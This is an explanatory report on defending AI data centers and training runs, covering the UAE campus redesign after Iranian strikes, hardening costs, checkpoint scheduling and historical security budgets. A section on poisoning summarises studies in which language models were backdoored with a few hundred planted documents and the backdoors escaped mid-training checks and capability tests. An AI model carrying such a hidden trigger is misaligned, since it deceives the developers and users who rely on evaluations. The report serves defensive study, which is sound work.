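A war has forced the United Arab Emirates to rethink the UAE-US AI Campus. Officials announced the campus during President Trump's visit in 2025 as a single site of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. In return for Nvidia chips and other US technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

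The campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (September 2026). Six people familiar with the matter spoke to Reuters anonymously, and four of them described the network. They said officials began their review soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, in the campaign that also damaged Amazon's data centers.

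In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, as a potential target. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also been attacked. The location had not been public, so secrecy had failed to protect the site before its first computers were running.

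The planners are considering several changes:

- building some halls underground
- putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast
- adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming
- using blast-resistant concrete
- installing more backup power and cooling.

The first phase is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, of which the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Reuters' sources expected this phase to continue with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review. Both accounts can be true, because the first phase can stay on schedule while planners redesign the rest. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's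 *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The executive has an interest in reassuring investors, and The National considered it unclear how far the work had progressed.

The redesign has no known cost estimate. Reuters could not determine how it would affect the budget or schedule, or how close officials were to a final plan.

The redesign would disperse only the later phases, which have not been built, and leave the $30 billion cluster as one large target at a site Iran has already shown on a map. If the later sites are small and scattered, the cluster will stand out even more. It should get interceptors and concrete first, according to the rule for dividing a budget against an attacker who sees the defenses. The threat also continues. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could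 become targets if the conflict resumed.

An attacker may care about who uses a site as well as how big it is. Ed Galvin, founder of the research firm DC Byte, doubts that Iran hit Amazon's sites by coincidence, since Amazon sells cloud services to the Israeli government. Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026) reports his view but cautions that it proves nothing about Iran's motives. If he is right, moving military data into a mountain could also make the remaining halls safer, because Iran would gain less from hitting them. This would work only if Iran knew about the move and believed it had happened.

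### What each option does

The table compares the main kinds of protection. "Missing" means that none of Reuters, The National and Bloomberg Government gives a figure for the cost. The delays are rough judgments, except the one for burial.

| Option | What it stops | Cost | Delay to construction | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and perimeter | Intruders and vehicles | Missing | Little | Slower repairs if entry checks are strict |
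| Blast protection | Fragments, near misses, some small drones | Missing | Small in a new design, larger in a finished hall | None if it leaves cooling unobstructed |
| Drone and missile defense | Drones and some missiles | Missing | Little, if interceptors are available | None |
| Backup power and cooling | Loss of the grid or a cooling plant | $1 billion to $6 billion for 1 gigawatt of new power; cooling missing | Little, if crews can build it alongside the halls | Fewer interruptions |
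| Burial | Drones and many bombs and missiles | Missing as a separate figure | Construction takes three to five times as long | Late start, difficult cooling and expansion |
| Dispersal | Loss of the whole project in one strike | Missing | A new grid connection for each site | Can be slower if one run spans several sites |

Security companies now offer guards from the start of construction, along with cameras, biometric checkpoints and robot dogs. Guards are useful against intruders but can't stop a missile, and they may slow repairs, since technicians in a large cluster have to replace failed hardware every day. An owner could avoid some of the delay by clearing a permanent repair crew in advance, but the crew would need careful vetting because each member would have the access a saboteur wants.

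Concrete would probably protect a data hall better against drones and debris than against missiles, as it has at Ukraine's substations. It cannot fully enclose the cooling system, which has to release heat outdoors. If an owner strengthens only the halls, an attack on the cooling system could still shut down the computers.

A private company cannot normally operate missile interceptors, so a government would have to provide them and might also pay for them. Interceptors suit a compact campus, where one set can cover every hall. The UAE is considering both interceptors and dispersal, but spreading 5 gigawatts over five distant sites may require five sets or leave some sites less protected.

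The National reports prices for two projects that help estimate the cost of backup power. A new 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant intended for data centers has $980 million in financing, about 3 percent of the cost of the first phase of the UAE campus. A solar and battery project that will supply 1 gigawatt around the clock costs $6.1 billion, about 20 percent. Its batteries hold 19 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the cluster for 19 hours without sun or grid power. Both projects are main supplies, so these prices are probably near the top of the range for a backup. A much smaller backup would be enough to save the run's progress and keep the cooling on while the computers shut down safely.

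Backup power also helps in ordinary grid failures, so it is easier to justify than concrete or interceptors when the owner is unsure whether anyone will attack. According to Lee, a network equipment failure in 2021 took an Amazon region down for five hours without any attack and cost the company $34 million in revenue.

Dispersal is expensive partly because separate sites cannot share spares. Suppose a campus needs 10 cooling units and keeps one spare, for a total of 11. If the owner splits the campus into five sites that need two units each, and every site keeps its own spare, the total rises to 15. The same applies to generators and transformers. Each site also needs its own grid connection and guards.

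If capacity is split equally among five sites, a strike that destroys one removes a fifth of it. This benefit depends on the sites being able to work separately. If one training run needs all five, they form a weakest-link system in which losing any site stops the run, and the owner may be worse off than with a single site. Dispersal also gives limited protection against an attacker with many drones, like the one that hit three Yandex sites within days.

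An underground data center is protected against more kinds of weapon than any other option allows, but it takes the longest to build. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, and Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, reports that parts of Dubai's new airport may go there too. An underground data center still depends on power, cooling and network links from the surface, just as Iran's nuclear site at Natanz depended on its electricity supply.

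### What insurers charge for the risk

Owners can also insure against part of the financial loss. Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, as Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* explains. The Fairmont the Palm hotel in Dubai, for example, was insured against terrorism and sabotage but lacked the extra policy for war losses when a fire broke out there early in the war. Owners should read the definitions closely, because the same drone attack could count as sabotage or war depending on who launched it.

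In the second month of the war with Iran, war-risk cover for real estate in the Persian Gulf typically cost 6 to 8 percent of a property's value, compared with well under 1 percent in peacetime. At those rates, covering the UAE's $30 billion cluster would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, compared with less than $300 million in peacetime. The actual price could be quite different, because the quoted rates are for property in general and insurers may be unwilling to cover a single site worth $30 billion.

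These prices roughly show how large insurers think the risk is. At a yearly rate of 7 percent, insurers would break even if one insured property in 14 were completely lost each year. They also need to cover expenses and make a profit, so they presumably expected fewer losses than that. But they had little relevant experience with data centers. According to the insurance broker Howden, whose analysis Világgazdaság describes, Iran's strikes were the first known deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers.

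The premium can also be used to estimate the value of protection. If insurers lowered the rate by one percentage point for a $30 billion site with interceptors or a second power supply, the owner would save $300 million a year. Protection is worth more than this to an AI developer, because insurance can pay for new chips but cannot restore months of lost lead. Insurance also does not deter a rival who wants to cause delay.

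### Whether hardening is worth it

AI policy researchers were already arguing about these options before the strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and they call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, so it would fail if an owner could protect a site at a reasonable price.

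Hendrycks and Khoja argue that nothing can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one has problems beyond cost and delay. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the small underground sites that already exist. An owner who later wanted ten times as many chips could hardly expand the hall, and a rival could sabotage the project during the long construction. They also argue that defending a project against all its vulnerabilities soon would take so much time and effort that the project would become much less competitive.

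Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. They expect AI work to depend less on any one building as developers learn to spread it across many sites, and they think a sufficiently motivated military project could build hardened data centers underground.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly concludes that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have damaged, and MIRI expects missiles and drones to have similar trouble reaching enough of a project's hardware. This argument is strong for a project with many independent sites but much weaker for a single campus, where an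 attacker could destroy the only substation instead of reaching the computers.

The events of 2026 support some of Wildeford and Delaney's answers more than others. Rebuilding was slow at Amazon's sites, while Yandex moved its cloud customers fairly quickly. But cloud services are easier to move than a large training cluster, and Yandex did not say when its supercomputers would return. According to Reuters' sources, the UAE's planners now favor dispersal, though they have yet to build a dispersed site or train a model on one.

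Hardening a gigawatt-scale AI data center by putting it underground remains untested. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves, but these don't show that anyone can cool that many chips inside a mountain. The UAE's choices so far fit Hendrycks and colleagues' view fairly well. The first phase is staying where it is, and the sources mention mountains only for the most sensitive data.

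But the strikes also show that an owner can benefit from protection that would not stop a hypersonic missile. Iran and Ukraine damaged data centers with drones, which interceptors, jamming and concrete can often defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about a contest between superpowers, about which the strikes provide little evidence. An owner whose likely attacker is Iran has more options it can afford than one whose likely attacker is China or the United States.

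Their estimate of several hundred billion dollars also covers the whole project, and they don't say how much of it is for burial. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the price of the UAE's first phase, a 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion even above ground. Without a separate price for burial, an owner cannot work out how many chips it would have to give up to pay for it.

Their estimate of the delay is more useful. Suppose a surface hall takes two years to build, so a buried one takes six to ten. An owner who builds on the surface and loses the hall on the day it opens can have a replacement by year four, if it can get the chips. It could lose that one too and still open a third in year six, when the buried hall would open at the earliest. On time alone, burial therefore makes sense only if the owner expects a rival to destroy the site repeatedly, as the Allies did at Leuna, and doesn't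 have to finish the project within a few years.

Burying data halls could still make financial sense, because each hall destroyed might mean losing billions of dollars' worth of chips. The owner could also build the first halls on the surface and later ones underground, which would avoid delaying the whole project. The UAE may end up with a similar arrangement.

Hendrycks and colleagues also object that hardening can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A rival may see the construction of an underground data center as a bid for dominance and strike before it is finished. They would like states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. In the contest model, burying a data center makes an attack less likely to succeed but may raise W, the attacker's gain from a successful attack, while the site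 is still exposed.

Wildeford and Delaney describe the opposite strategy, in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They admit this would be risky, but do not think it obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules. The better strategy depends on why the rival would attack. Iran threatened the UAE's campus during a war with the United States, before any plans to bury it were reported, so an underground hall there would probably not make Iran much more hostile. The risk of provoking a rival is greater when the two states are at peace and racing to build the same technology.

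Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that the threat of sabotage can slow a rival even if nobody carries it out, because the rival has to spend money on hardening instead of research. The rival loses some of its lead even if the hardening works.

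## Protecting training runs from outages and tampering

A saboteur can delay an AI project without damaging a building, by interrupting a training run or corrupting its inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues list both physical attacks and covert operations that degrade training runs among a rival's options. An interruption is obvious and usually loses the owner minutes or hours of work, while corruption can go unnoticed for months.

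### From raw data to a finished model

A training run is part of a longer process, and a saboteur can interfere at every stage.

1. Data. The developer gathers text and other material, much of it from the public web, filters it, and converts it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. An attacker can post harmful text where the developer will collect it, or alter the stored files.
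2. Code. Engineers combine their own programs with open-source packages. In December 2022, according to Guo and Tomlinson, attackers used a malicious package called torchtriton to target PyTorch, a popular training framework.
3. Chips and firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a machine. Malicious firmware can survive a new operating system and even a new disk. Servers also contain a small processor that lets administrators switch them off remotely, so an attacker who controls these processors could stop a whole cluster.
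4. The run. Thousands of chips each process some of the data, combine their results, adjust the model's weights, and repeat. After this pretraining, the developer trains the model further on smaller, selected data sets, a stage called post-training.
5. Stored weights. The run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its current state. An attacker can delete checkpoints or alter them.
6. Evaluation. The developer tests the model before using it. An attacker who falsifies the results can hide earlier damage or make a good model look bad.

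### Why failures stop a run but rarely destroy it

Most large runs are synchronous, so every chip waits for the others at each step. This makes a run a weakest-link system while it operates, because one failed chip can hold up all the rest. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At that rate, each chip and its share of the supporting equipment would cause an interruption only about once every six years.

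The work already done is much safer because it survives as long as one good checkpoint remains, which makes the stored copies a best-shot system. An attacker who destroys one server stops the run but erases only the progress since the last save.

An insider whose password opens every storage system could still delete all the copies, so at least one should be offline and out of reach of the run's administrators. Storage is cheap compared with the run, since the weights of a leading model take up only terabytes, according to RAND. But each copy is another place to steal from, so although the owner needs only one copy to survive (a best-shot system), the weights are only as safe from theft as the least protected copy (a weakest-link system). The owner can encrypt the copies, but must then protect the keys from theft and loss.

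### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let δ be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and τ (tau) the time between saves. Saving takes up a share δ/τ of the run's time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs a share τ/(2M). The total,

δ/τ + τ/(2M),

is lowest when

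τ = √(2δM).

John Young published this formula in 1974. At the best interval, the run loses a share √(2δ/M) of its time.

If saving a training run's progress takes one minute and failures come every three hours, the owner should save every 19 minutes and will lose about 10.5 percent of the run's time. If a saboteur doubles the rate of failures, the owner should save every 13 minutes and will lose about 15 percent. The loss grows with the square root of both the failure rate and the time each save takes, so the saboteur has to cause four times as many failures to double the loss, and the owner can halve it by cutting the time per save to a quarter.

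The formula leaves out total restart time, which is proportional to the number of failures. The table adds ten minutes for each failure.

| Time between failures | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 minutes | 19 minutes | 10.5% | 5.6% | 16% |
| 90 minutes | 13 minutes | 14.9% | 11.1% | 26% |
| 45 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 21.1% | 22.2% | 43% |

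An owner who expects attacks should therefore speed up restarts as well as saves. Meta kept its run productive more than 90 percent of the time, so its saves and restarts must have taken less time than those in the first row.

The formula also assumes that failures come at random. A saboteur who can see when the run saves can strike just before each save and destroy a full interval's work, instead of the half that a random failure destroys on average. The owner must then redo as much work as if there were twice as many random failures, so the owner should keep the schedule secret.

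### Continuing through failures

Checkpoints alone protect a training run less well as clusters grow. If Meta's cluster had ten times as many chips of the same reliability, it would fail about every 18 minutes. If each save took one minute, the run would lose about a third of its time, not counting restarts.

Guo and Tomlinson describe software that repairs a failure locally instead of sending the whole run back to a checkpoint. In a technique called dynamic replay, the surviving machines recompute only the part of the current step that a fault destroyed. If such software handles nine out of ten failures, the run has to return to a checkpoint every 30 hours instead of every three. The best interval between saves then rises to an hour, and the loss falls from 10.5 to 3.3 percent, plus the short time spent on local repairs.

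Local repairs cannot make up for the loss of a whole site, but a run that spans several sites may be able to continue without one of them. Microsoft, for example, connects data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so they can train one model together almost in real time.

The benefit of splitting a run across sites depends on whether the run can continue when one is missing. Suppose an attack disables one of five equal sites for 30 days. A run that needs all five loses 30 days, while a run that can continue on four loses about six. The owner should test this by disconnecting a site during a real run, as Yandex did with its data centers.

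Long connections also give attackers more to target. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between sites or insert themselves into it. Sites that exchange results less often can work alone for longer when a cable breaks, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

### Why the loss from tampering depends on detection

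Restoring a checkpoint undoes tampering only if the checkpoint is older than the tampering. If a saboteur corrupts a 90-day run on day 10, an owner who notices a day later has to repeat one day of work, while one who notices only in the final evaluation has to repeat 80 days.

An owner who deletes checkpoints after a week would have to restart from the beginning if it took 20 days to discover the corruption. Keeping one checkpoint a week for the whole run requires only about 13 copies and limits the extra loss to a week. If the corruption was in the data from the start, even the oldest checkpoint may be useless.

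The same formula can help the owner decide how often to check for tampering. Suppose a thorough check stops the cluster for two hours, and the owner expects tampering about once in 100 days. The best interval between checks is about four days, and the checks and repeated work together take about 4 percent of the run's time. If the owner expects tampering once in 1,000 days, the interval rises to about 13 days and the share of time falls to 1.3 percent.

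This calculation assumes a check always finds the problem. If each check has a 50 percent chance of finding it, the average delay before detection triples, from half an interval to one and a half. A skilled saboteur will study the checks and try to pass them, so the owner should vary the checks.

### Silent hardware errors

A defective chip can give a wrong answer without any sign of trouble. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass factory tests. Google uses software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to deal with them. Researchers have shown that attackers can cause memory errors in AI chips that make a model much less accurate.

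The owner of a training run may not be able to tell a faulty chip from sabotage, but can defend against both by repeating some of the work on other chips and comparing the answers. Repeating everything would double the computing bill, so most owners would have to check only a sample. If the owner checks 1 percent of the steps, catching a chip that errs at every step will take about 100 steps on average, and catching one that errs once in 1,000 steps will take about 100,000.

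Rounding complicates the comparison, because a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. The owner has to either fix the order, which may slow the run, or ignore small differences, which could let a careful saboteur's changes go unnoticed.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

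The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model reads a trigger phrase. The intended behavior was to produce gibberish. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

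They measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, even though those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data.

The backdoor also appeared late. According to Anthropic, the models trained with 250 documents began to produce gibberish only between about 45 and 75 percent of the way through training. A developer who tested the largest model halfway through would have missed the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

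In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The same was true when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

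The study does not show that a rival could sabotage a leading developer this way. The largest model tested was far smaller than the best current ones, and producing gibberish is a simpler behavior to teach than, say, writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. More training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

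They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, which an outsider usually cannot do. Anthropic considers access to the data the attacker's main problem. It describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the developer can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack.

### What filters and later training remove

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether attackers could get text into training data by simulating poisoned comments on public web pages. About 72 percent of the comments survived the conversion of the pages to plain text, but only 5.5 percent of those survived the filters that remove low-quality pages. Since few pages have comment sections, an attacker would reach only about 0.13 percent of all pages, which is still more than Wikipedia's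 share of the data set they examined. Text planted through online advertisements did not survive this processing.

Some developers also have an AI model rewrite their data. The rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Post-training weakened the bias that the comments produced, more so in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent.

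But an owner cannot rely on post-training to remove every kind of poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor from pretraining survived clean post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal it.

A backdoor may suit a rival who wants to misuse the finished model better than one who wants to delay it. A rival seeking delay would gain more by making the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the loss of quality, Δ, grows with the poisoned share of the data, ε (epsilon). Their results roughly followed the rule

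Δ ≈ Cε^*a*,

where C and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Halder and colleagues prove that *a* would normally be 2 if the model's training objective changed smoothly as the poisoned share grew. Filters that removed 90 percent of the poison would then remove 99 percent of the damage. But the measured values of *a* were not whole numbers. If *a* were 0.5, for example, the same filters would remove only about 68 percent of the damage. They suggest that models learn a lot from rare examples, and that training that preserves those examples also gives the poison more influence.

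Their experiments used a larger share of poisoned data than the backdoor studies did. A saboteur would therefore probably need much more access to degrade a model broadly than to plant a backdoor, and a developer would have a better chance of noticing.

### Records, rebuilds and second signatures

Since no filter catches everything, the owner also needs to know who changed what and when. Four kinds of defense help with this.

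Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. When the owner finds a bad file, they can use the record to see when the run first used it and which checkpoints are clean, which can save weeks of repeated work. But a web page with an accurate record can still contain poisoned data, so the owner still has to filter the data.

With reproducible builds, two teams turn the same source code into a working program on separate machines and compare the results. A difference may mean that someone tampered with one of the machines. The method does not catch a malicious package that both teams include. For firmware, Guo and Tomlinson recommend a tamper-resistant component in each server that verifies the software before it runs.

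Independent checks make it harder to falsify an evaluation. A separate team can hold its own copy of the weights and keep some of its tests secret from the people who run the training. Several checks form a best-shot system for detection, since only one has to find the problem, but they add little if they all rely on the same records or administrator.

Split authority means that no one person can change the data or code, or delete checkpoints. Suppose one in 100 employees with access works for a rival. If two randomly chosen employees have to approve each change, the chance that both work for the rival is about one in 10,000. This advantage disappears if the saboteur can pick a colleague who approves changes without reading them. Since AI agents can be insiders too, a person should approve their critical changes.

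### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for AI security, from a 2024 RAND study, deals with theft. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 covers professional hackers making a moderate effort, and Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 covers routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

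RAND asked 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how feasible each kind of attack would be for each class of attacker. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 kinds of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity and availability are important but does not cover them, so a high level on its scale does not guarantee protection against sabotage.

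Two later works build on this scale. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets five similar levels for protecting research ideas and lists 44 ways those ideas could leak. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on Level 5. Its first version covers measures that an owner has to plan years ahead, such as construction and hardware purchases. For physical security, it draws on US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence.

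The table gives a rough judgment of which measures against theft also help against sabotage. It also lists some measures that are needed only against sabotage.

| Measure | Theft of weights | Outages | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong, because the files are so large | No help | No help |
| Encrypted storage | Strong if the keys are safe | No help | Helps if the owner also signs the files digitally |
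| Staff vetting and split authority | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Startup checks on firmware | Helps | Helps a little | Helps |
| No internet connection | Strong | Stops remote attackers but can slow repairs | Helps, except against data poisoned earlier |
| Data provenance | No help | No help | Helps find bad data and clean checkpoints |
| Offline checkpoints | Slightly harmful, as each is another target | Preserve finished work | Help if one is old enough |
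| Fault-tolerant software | No help | Strong against scattered failures | No help |

A developer who has prepared only for theft could have the first two measures and still be almost as easy to sabotage as without them. Offline checkpoints and better records are probably the cheapest additions, since neither requires a new building or many more chips.

Guo and Tomlinson do not estimate how much their recommendations would cost or how much they would slow a run, but they note that detailed logging must not reduce computing speed. The examples above suggest that regularly checking for tampering and repeating a 1 percent sample of the work would together take about 5 percent of a run's time if the owner expects tampering once every 100 days. Staff would also spend time on reviews and approvals.

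Some strategists might prefer developers to stop after protecting against theft. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, states can restrain each other through threats of sabotage only if security is strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Limits on outgoing data fit that arrangement. Offline checkpoints and fault-tolerant software undermine it because they help a project recover from the sabotage a rival threatens.

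## What past high-security programs spent on security

To check whether the cost of the protections chosen for a data center and its training runs is reasonable, an owner can compare the project's security share (its security spending divided by its total budget) with the shares of earlier programs that expected spies and saboteurs. However, few of those programs recorded their security spending separately, and the ones that did counted different things.

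### What the records contain

The closest precedent is probably the Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion spent on the project through 1945 by site and purpose, but has no separate line for security. The factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State accounted for about 84 percent of the total, and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the bombs, accounted for 4 percent.

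A report by the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the program after the war, gives staffing figures instead of spending. In mid-1953 one of its field offices had 369 guards, 67 couriers and 156 security administrators, up from 112 administrators three years earlier. The number of administrators vetting staff had risen from 29 to 45, while the number working on physical security had risen only from 22 to 23.

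The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains US nuclear warheads. It requested $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $27.44 billion for weapons programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

The US government has also estimated what it spends on protecting classified information. The estimates include physical security, computer security, staff vetting and the work of classifying documents (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). In fiscal year 2010, government agencies spent $10.17 billion and contractors spent $1.25 billion (Federation of American Scientists, 2011). By fiscal year 2017, agency spending had grown to $18.39 billion (infoDOCKET, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, 2018) and contractor spending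 to $1.5 billion (FCW, *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system*, 2018).

In May 2024, the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that around 8 percent of its employees worked in "security-adjacent areas" and that it expected this share to grow. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models, to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees.

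The table puts these figures side by side. A blank cell marks a missing figure, not a zero.

| Program | Year | Security spending | Total | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | | $1.89 billion | | Construction, operations, materials, research and overhead |
| Atomic Energy Commission, one field office | 1953 | 592 people | | | Guards, couriers and security administrators |
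| US classified information | 2010 | $11.4 billion | | | 41 agencies and their contractors |
| US classified information | 2017 | $19.9 billion | | | Government agencies and contractors |
| NNSA | 2027 (request) | | $32.8 billion | | Weapons, nonproliferation, naval reactors and salaries |
| Anthropic | 2024 | | | 8% of employees | People in security-adjacent work |
| Anthropic | 2025 (estimate of need) | | | 5–10% of employees | Security and security-adjacent work under ASL-3 |

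No row lists both a security budget in dollars and the total budget it was part of. The only shares listed are shares of staff, all from one company. Commercial nuclear plants and banks would be useful to add because private owners pay for much of their security, as they would at an AI data center.

### Costs that a security budget leaves out

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information they need for their job. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, the Army organized employees into small teams that could not discuss each other's work. It also told suppliers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and plant managers split orders for raw materials among several firms. These measures took time and money, but accountants would have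 recorded the expense as research or purchasing rather than security.

The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the discovery of a practical route to the bomb by 18 months. He was one of the policy's harshest critics, and his estimate can't be tested. But even a much shorter delay would have been expensive. At the Manhattan Project's average rate of spending from 1942 to 1945, one month cost about $39 million, more than the $37 million that Brookings lists for government overhead for the entire period.

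Anthropic's figures also leave out the time that security rules take from other employees. The company wrote in 2024 that the ASL-3 standard would mean changing "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". Its plans included several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and approval by more than one person for access to model weights, and Anthropic (2026) still lists them. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 80 work on security, and the rules take up about 5 percent of the other 920 employees' time. That time equals the work of 46 full-time employees, and counting it raises security's share of staff time from 8 percent to about 13 percent.

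A site's location and construction can also provide security. The Army's Oak Ridge reservation covered some 59,000 acres, with a river on three sides and a patrolled fence on the fourth, according to the Tennessee Encyclopedia. The Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge Town Site* explains that the Army built a town there partly because security officers wanted to keep workers away from the public. The Army also needed the town because the area had no spare housing and the roads to Knoxville were poor.

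The cost of the town and its services probably falls largely under Brookings' $156 million line for Oak Ridge's headquarters and central utilities. The Manhattan District's *CEW Central Facilities*, a volume of the project's own history, mentions security systems together with water, roads and electricity. Attributing a tenth of the $156 million to security would add 0.8 percentage points to security's share of the project's cost, and attributing half would add 4.1 points. Security spending is also hard to separate out for the MX shelters and the mountain over Fordow, because the protection was part of the construction.

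Other organizations may pay for some of the protection. The Manhattan Project's security division drew 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from a War Department pool, and the FBI and the Army's Western Defense Command investigated spies for it. Even spending on the bomb itself could end up in another budget. Brookings's estimate of the project's cost leaves out $76 million, in 1996 dollars, that the Army Air Forces spent modifying bombers and training their crews, though including it would have added only about 0.4 percent.

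The Atomic Energy Commission's count of guards may have a similar gap. The field office was responsible for 423 facilities but had only 369 guards. Many of the facilities belonged to contractors, who presumably guarded many of the sites themselves. An AI developer that rents data center space would likewise pay for guards through its rent, and one whose government supplied missile interceptors might pay nothing for them.

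The National Coalition for History notes that the 2010 estimate of classification costs excludes the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and several other intelligence agencies. All the estimates cover only the protection of information, so they include a guard outside a vault of secret documents but not a spare transformer that keeps a weapons plant running.

### Why a share can change when protection does not

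NNSA's request for weapons programs is 35 percent higher than the amount Congress approved for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. If security were 5 percent of the approved amount and its funding rose by 10 percent, its share would fall to about 4.1 percent of the request, even though the sites would have more money for guards and fences. Security's share rises when a large construction program ends and the guards stay, even if security spending does not increase.

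The share spent on security also depends on which budget total is used. The Congressional Research Service calculates that NNSA's whole budget would rise by 29 percent, while Williams (2026), testifying to Congress for the agency, put the increase at 12 percent. Both figures are correct, but Williams counts about $3.9 billion that the agency had received for the previous year through a separate law. If NNSA had spent $1 billion on security that year, the share would be 3.9 percent without the extra money and 3.4 percent with it.

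Older totals are even less certain. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998) reports that the US government never tried to track everything it spent on nuclear weapons. Schwartz estimates that it spent almost $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars, and calls this a minimum. The estimate assumes that nuclear weapons accounted for 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose forces after 1945. If they accounted for 20 percent, the total would be $400 billion higher.

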